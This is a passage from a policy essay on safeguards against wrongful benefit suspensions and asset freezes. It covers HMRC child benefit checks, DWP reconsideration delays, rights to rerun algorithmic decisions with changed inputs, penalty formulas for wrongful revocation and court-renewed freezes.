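Since March 2026, HMRC has given parents at least a month to reply before it suspends a payment, and another month before it makes a final decision. By late July it had closed about 650 of these new cases and found almost half of the families ineligible, up from 39% earlier. This improvement can't be credited to notice, because HMRC had also restored the payroll check and excluded Northern Irish parents who travelled to the Republic. The pilot had found 61% of the families it contacted ineligible, even though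 it suspended payments first. Notice mainly lets families keep their payments while HMRC checks its facts.

These figures allow a rough version of the *Mathews* test. A month of child benefit for one child is about £117. By suspending payments a month early, HMRC saved £117 on each of the 39% who were ineligible, or about £46 per family investigated. The other 61% waited for money they were owed. Early suspension was therefore worthwhile only if the delay harmed an eligible family by less than about £75. At the pilot's 61% ineligibility rate, the break-even harm would have been about £183, which makes HMRC's original decision to suspend first easier to defend. Both break-even figures would be lower if HMRC could later recover some of the overpayments.

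A hearing can also reveal facts that no database holds. Inside Housing's *DWP's direct payments to landlords from Universal Credit 'unlawful', High Court rules* describes how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) diverted a tenant's benefits to his landlord in England to cover arrears. The DWP had not asked him first, so it did not know that he was disputing the rent. His only remedy was a later review, which could take 50 days or more. The DWP argued that such payments protect tenants from eviction, but the court held that the DWP had to hear from the tenant before deciding. Some private tenants already had seven days to object, which suggests that a short notice period is practical.

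### Direct access to a tribunal that hears new evidence

Notice helps less if the administrator misunderstands the reply and nobody else can hear the case. In the UK, most people who dispute a benefit decision must ask the DWP to reconsider it before they can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The tribunal is independent of the DWP and accepts new evidence, but the DWP controls how soon a claimant can appeal.

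The Upper Tribunal's *A.P. v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025) shows how that control can delay an appeal. A man disputed how the DWP had treated his housing costs in universal credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. The DWP declined to issue the notice that concludes a reconsideration, saying that his complaint raised a "policy issue". The First-tier Tribunal struck out his appeal because he did not have the notice. He represented himself before the Upper Tribunal, which ruled in his favour in October 2025. By then he had spent about a year establishing that he could appeal. The Upper Tribunal held that the DWP's conduct could only mean that it had considered whether to revise its decision.

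Four days later, three judges ruled on appeals by claimants who had asked the DWP to revise earlier decisions. Garden Court North, the barristers' chambers that represented one of the claimants, says in *Social security appeal rights strengthened by major appeal court decision* (2025) that the ruling strengthens appeal rights for people who allege an official error.

Most people who face this barrier are waiting. In October 2026, 88,500 reconsiderations of universal credit and 71,000 of the disability benefit PIP were outstanding, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The total was 173,000 with the two other benefits the answer lists. Toth reports in *Woman wrongly denied Pip for using noise-cancelling headphones and Alexa, court rules* that 129,000 cases were waiting for the tribunal, the next stage, and that benefit appeals took nine months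 on average. People won 74% of the PIP appeals that reached the tribunal, though those who persist that far probably have stronger cases than those who give up.

Abolishing reconsideration could make the tribunal's queue much longer. A queue of 129,000 cases and a nine-month wait imply that the tribunal clears roughly 14,300 cases a month. At that pace, it would need about another year if all 173,000 outstanding reconsiderations went there instead. Many of them probably involve simple mistakes that the DWP can correct more cheaply.

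A better arrangement would let people request a reconsideration and file an appeal on the same day. The DWP could reconsider while the case waited for the tribunal, and the appeal would end early if the DWP gave the claimant everything she had asked for. If the DWP did not reply, she would keep her place in the queue. Medicare Advantage has a similar safeguard in its automatic second-level review.

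### A right to test the decision with changed inputs

A claimant who reaches a tribunal still has to show what went wrong, and she may have little evidence if software made the decision. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of someone who is told that her risk score was 0.73. She knows the reason for the decision but can't check whether the score was right. Stewart proposes a right to have the administrator run the software again with changed inputs and show her whether the result changes. She could request this before going to court, and the administrator would not have to disclose the program.

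A Robodebt recipient with this right could have asked the department to recalculate her debt using the income on her payslips instead of her average income. If the debt had fallen from A$6,500 to zero, she would have known that averaging had created it. An Uber driver could ask the company to rerun its fraud check without one detour and see whether the software still flagged her.

Stewart distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail. A person may get no explanation, or an explanation without evidence. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or reach a reviewer who follows no clear standard. Or she may win and get no correction. The right to run a test addresses only the lack of evidence.

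Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 to see how much evidence matters. Among those with a result, people with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people without it succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly explain much of this gap. The measure of access may also partly reflect the strength of the claim in borderline cases, where Stewart recorded partial access if plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the software. People with strong cases can do that more easily. In six disputes over online platforms, the plaintiffs had full access and still lost because US law shielded the companies from liability.

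Testing would also help people who want to cheat. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possible range of a secret threshold, so ten tests could locate a threshold between 0 and 1,000 to within about one unit. An administrator could limit the number of tests, or let a licensed representative run them, as Stewart suggests for high-risk uses. Rules that depend on facts that are hard to fake, such as date of birth, need less protection.

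Language models raise another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same file on different runs. If a model refuses an application in 30% of runs, a single approval after a change to the file proves little. The administrator would need to run the original and changed files many times on the version of the model that made the decision, so it would have to keep old versions working at least until the appeal deadline had passed.

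### Remedies that correct the rule for everyone

If a test shows that a program miscalculates one woman's debt, the same fault probably affects others who have never complained. A tribunal with system-wide powers could order the administrator to correct the program, find everyone the fault had affected, and reopen their cases without waiting for them to apply. The last step matters because many people never apply, even for compensation they have already been awarded.

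HMRC partly did this in late 2025. After calls, press reports and questions from members of Parliament, it ran a simplified payroll check on the families it had already suspended. According to the National Audit Office, this restored 5,327 payments by mid-November without the families having to appeal. HMRC began making changes two to four weeks after the problems emerged, far sooner than a court could have ruled. But it acted by choice and under public pressure, and an administrator might not act if the people it harmed drew less attention.

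Higher tribunals can also correct rules through precedent. Toth's article describes a university lecturer with autism and ADHD whose PIP claim failed partly because the First-tier Tribunal did not count her phone alarms and smart speaker as aids. The Upper Tribunal held that a device can be an aid even if people without disabilities also use it. The lecturer still needs a new hearing, but lower tribunals and the DWP must now apply that test to other claimants. Robodebt lacked such a precedent for years because the Australian department avoided appealing to a level that could set one.

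A tribunal cannot issue such a ruling until somebody finds the pattern. An outside auditor could find gross failures by checking a small random sample. Of the 826 Northern Irish families whom HMRC investigated, 744 turned out to be eligible, so a sample of 20 would on average have contained 18 eligible families. Detecting lower error rates requires larger samples. If an auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

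Abiri also proposes that administrators publish their rules and keep a stable log of changes. Without a log, an agency that discovers a fault in June may be unable to tell whether it began in May or three years earlier.

Critics object that a judge who has seen one case may write a bad rule for a million others. The South African Treasury says Twala's definition of income would cost R60 billion a year. A court could reduce the risk of a bad rule by ordering the administrator to stop using a faulty calculation and letting it propose a replacement by a set deadline. The court could also protect recipients in the meantime by pausing new revocations that rely on the disputed rule.

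### A price on wrongful revocation

An administrator that merely repays people who win appeals can profit from its mistakes, because it keeps the money of everyone else. Suppose it saves *B* by wrongly stopping a payment. The recipient appeals with probability *a* and wins with probability *s*, in which case the administrator repays *B* and also pays a penalty *P*. Its expected cost is then *as*(*B* + *P*). Wrongful revocation stops being profitable when this equals *B*, so the penalty must be at least

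*B*(1/(*as*) − 1)

If a tenth of wrongly treated people appeal and 80% of those win, *as* is 0.08 and the penalty is 11.5*B*. An administrator that wrongly kept £500 would have to return it and pay another £5,750.

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people respond to the expected punishment, so a fine has to rise as the chance of being caught falls. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) applies the same reasoning to companies that escape liability for some of the harm they cause. It bases the payment on the victim's harm, whereas the formula above only removes the administrator's gain. The difference is large when a small payment protects something valuable. If losing £500 costs a tenant £2,000 because her landlord evicts her, an administrator that loses 8% of the time would have to pay a total of £25,000 each time it loses to face the full expected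 harm.

The formula becomes impractical when hardly anyone appeals. About one Robodebt debt in 1,460 led to a tribunal decision on averaging, and 79% of those decisions went against the department. The formula would have required a penalty of about 1,850 times the debt, or A$3.7 million for a debt of A$2,000. Random audits would allow a smaller penalty. If an auditor also checked 10% of all revocations and caught every wrongful one among them, the chance of detection in the first example would rise from 8% to about 17%, and the penalty would fall from 11.5*B* to 4.8*B*.

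In practice, public agencies pay far less. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people over the child benefit suspensions, an average of about £63 each, according to the National Audit Office. Fewer than one in 250 of the eligible families received anything. HMRC considers the low total a sign that few people had complaints. Since people had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, the total may also be low because few of them applied.

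A larger fine might not change how an agency behaves, because taxpayers would pay it. It would probably have more effect on a private insurer, whose owners would lose the money, or on an agency whose fraud team had to pay from its own budget. The payer could also respond by making appeals harder, which would lower *a* and make the existing penalty too small. If only a tribunal ruling triggered the penalty, the administrator would avoid it by conceding claimants' strong cases just before the hearing. Penalizing every reversal would give staff a reason to defend mistakes they could have corrected. A reduced penalty for early correction might lessen both problems.

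### Freezes that expire unless an outsider renews them

Most people never appeal, so the default outcome matters a great deal. Usually the revocation stands, but an expiring freeze releases the money on a set date unless the administrator persuades an outsider to extend it.

Some legal restrictions already expire unless a court extends them. Under US federal rules, a judge's emergency order made without notice to the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for good reason without the other side's consent. Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act applies when a bank suspects money laundering and asks the authorities whether it may go ahead with a transaction. If they refuse within seven working days, the bank must generally hold the money for another 31 days. The authorities then need a court's permission to extend the hold, by at most 31 days at a time and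 186 days in all.

Under the same 31-day limits, the police would have needed three extensions to keep the Thai businessmen's USDT frozen for the 112 days before a judge issued a warrant. Tether could still have blocked the tokens within minutes, as it did, but investigators would have had to show a judge some evidence after a month.

This would take up court time. Tether froze 4,858 addresses in a year, and if half of them needed three extensions each, judges would hear about 7,300 applications. Some judges would approve them with little thought, especially if only the police appeared. The holder should therefore learn of the freeze before the first extension, unless a warning would endanger an investigation. The outsider could also release enough for rent and food while the rest stayed frozen, as British courts can do when they freeze bank accounts.

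If a freeze on stolen money expires automatically, a missed deadline could let a thief empty the account. A court might therefore keep a large disputed sum frozen for a few more days while it found out why nobody had applied to extend the freeze. Automatic expiry is less risky for benefits, because the agency is withholding its own payment and can usually stop it again later. HMRC still treats a parent's failure to reply as a reason to end child benefit, even though the parent may never have received the letters. An outsider could at least check a sample of those files to find out how many people HMRC had failed to reach.

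### When exit can replace appeal

Someone who can get the same thing elsewhere within days has little reason to appeal. Exit can replace an appeal if the alternative is similar enough, starts before the person's money runs out, and comes from a provider who will judge them independently. For example, if three banks each wrongly refuse 5% of applicants and their errors are independent, only one applicant in 8,000 is refused by all three, but if the banks all consult the same faulty fraud database, it is one in 20.

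Governments can make exit easier by requiring companies to hand over ratings and files, drop switching fees, and support common technical standards. These rules cost less than a tribunal, and companies that want new customers have a reason to cooperate. They work best for bookkeepers choosing an AI model or drivers in a city with several busy apps.

The option to switch providers does little for someone whose pension or relief grant has stopped, since no other provider owes her the money. A government could let her receive it through any of several banks, which would protect her from a bank's mistake but not from the agency's. Switching also leaves the original fault uncorrected. Hirschman worried that the people who leave first are often those who would have complained most effectively, so the people who remain may be worse off than before.

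### Protection against a later change in the law

None of these designs would have helped Nestor, whose pension ended because Congress had changed the law. A constitution can provide the immunity from the legislature that he lacked, as Illinois's does for public employees. It makes membership of a public pension scheme an enforceable contract whose benefits the state may not reduce. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court unanimously struck down a law that would have cut those pensions, although the schemes were more than $100 billion short of what they owed.

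That protection has mainly helped existing members of the schemes. Illinois had earlier created a less generous tier for employees hired from 2011, and taxpayers still have to cover the shortfall. A constitution that guaranteed everyone a share of AI profits could also favour the first generation, unless it gave the same right to people not yet born. If the guaranteed sum proved too high, the legislature would have to cut something else that people needed.

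Legislatures could instead keep the power to reduce payments, but only after a delay. The US Constitution prevents a change in congressional pay from taking effect until after the next House election. A similar rule for a public dividend would give voters a chance, before anyone lost money, to remove the legislators who had voted for a cut. It would need an exception for emergencies, which someone other than the legislature would have to declare. The rule would also have to cover cases where the state pays less than the legal formula provides, because Alaska reduced its dividend without amending the law.

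### How the designs depend on each other

Suppose an agency is about to stop 1,000 payments by mistake. If it gives no notice, 10% of the recipients appeal and 80% of those win, so 80 get their money back and 920 do not. If the agency first gives everyone a month to reply, and 700 prove that they qualify, only 300 lose their payments. Appeals at the same rates then restore 24, leaving 276. If an auditor discovers that a single fault caused 200 of the remaining errors, and a tribunal makes the agency reopen those cases, 76 remain. This invented example shows why an agency that decides many cases at once needs remedies that do not rely on each person to act.

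Each design in the example also depends on something else. A month's notice doesn't help someone whose evidence nobody will accept, and the auditor's discovery helps nobody unless a tribunal can act on it. Penalties need either frequent appeals or regular audits to work. Tests with changed inputs help mainly when a reviewer can rule on the result. An expiring freeze protects the holder only if the person who renews it is independent enough to refuse.

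Fraud and cost are serious objections, especially if payments continue until an appeal ends. At £27.05 a week, an ineligible parent who appealed to keep her child benefit would collect about £1,055 during a nine-month wait. If all 9,300 ineligible families from HMRC's first round did this, it would cost £9.8 million, about a sixth of the £60 million that HMRC says the exercise saved. If the tribunal decided in six weeks, it would cost about £1.5 million. A government that wants to keep paying people during appeals has good reason to fund faster tribunals.

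One month's notice is much cheaper. It would have cost HMRC about £1.1 million for the same 9,300 families, assuming one child each, and HMRC could have tried to recover some of it. But notice before a stablecoin freeze could give a thief time to move the stolen money, which can take minutes. Whether notice should come before or after a suspension or freeze depends on what each side can get back. An administrator may have only one chance to stop a theft, but it can usually suspend a small monthly payment later.

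Skipping the safeguards can also be expensive. The Australian government expected Robodebt's budget package to save A$1.7 billion. It later refunded or cancelled about that much in debts and agreed to pay up to A$660 million more in settlements and costs.

Some of the extra cost is payments to people who had qualified all along, which South Africa's government would have to make if its checks were accurate. A government that cannot afford these payments would have to narrow the entitlement openly, and people could challenge that decision in court or at an election.
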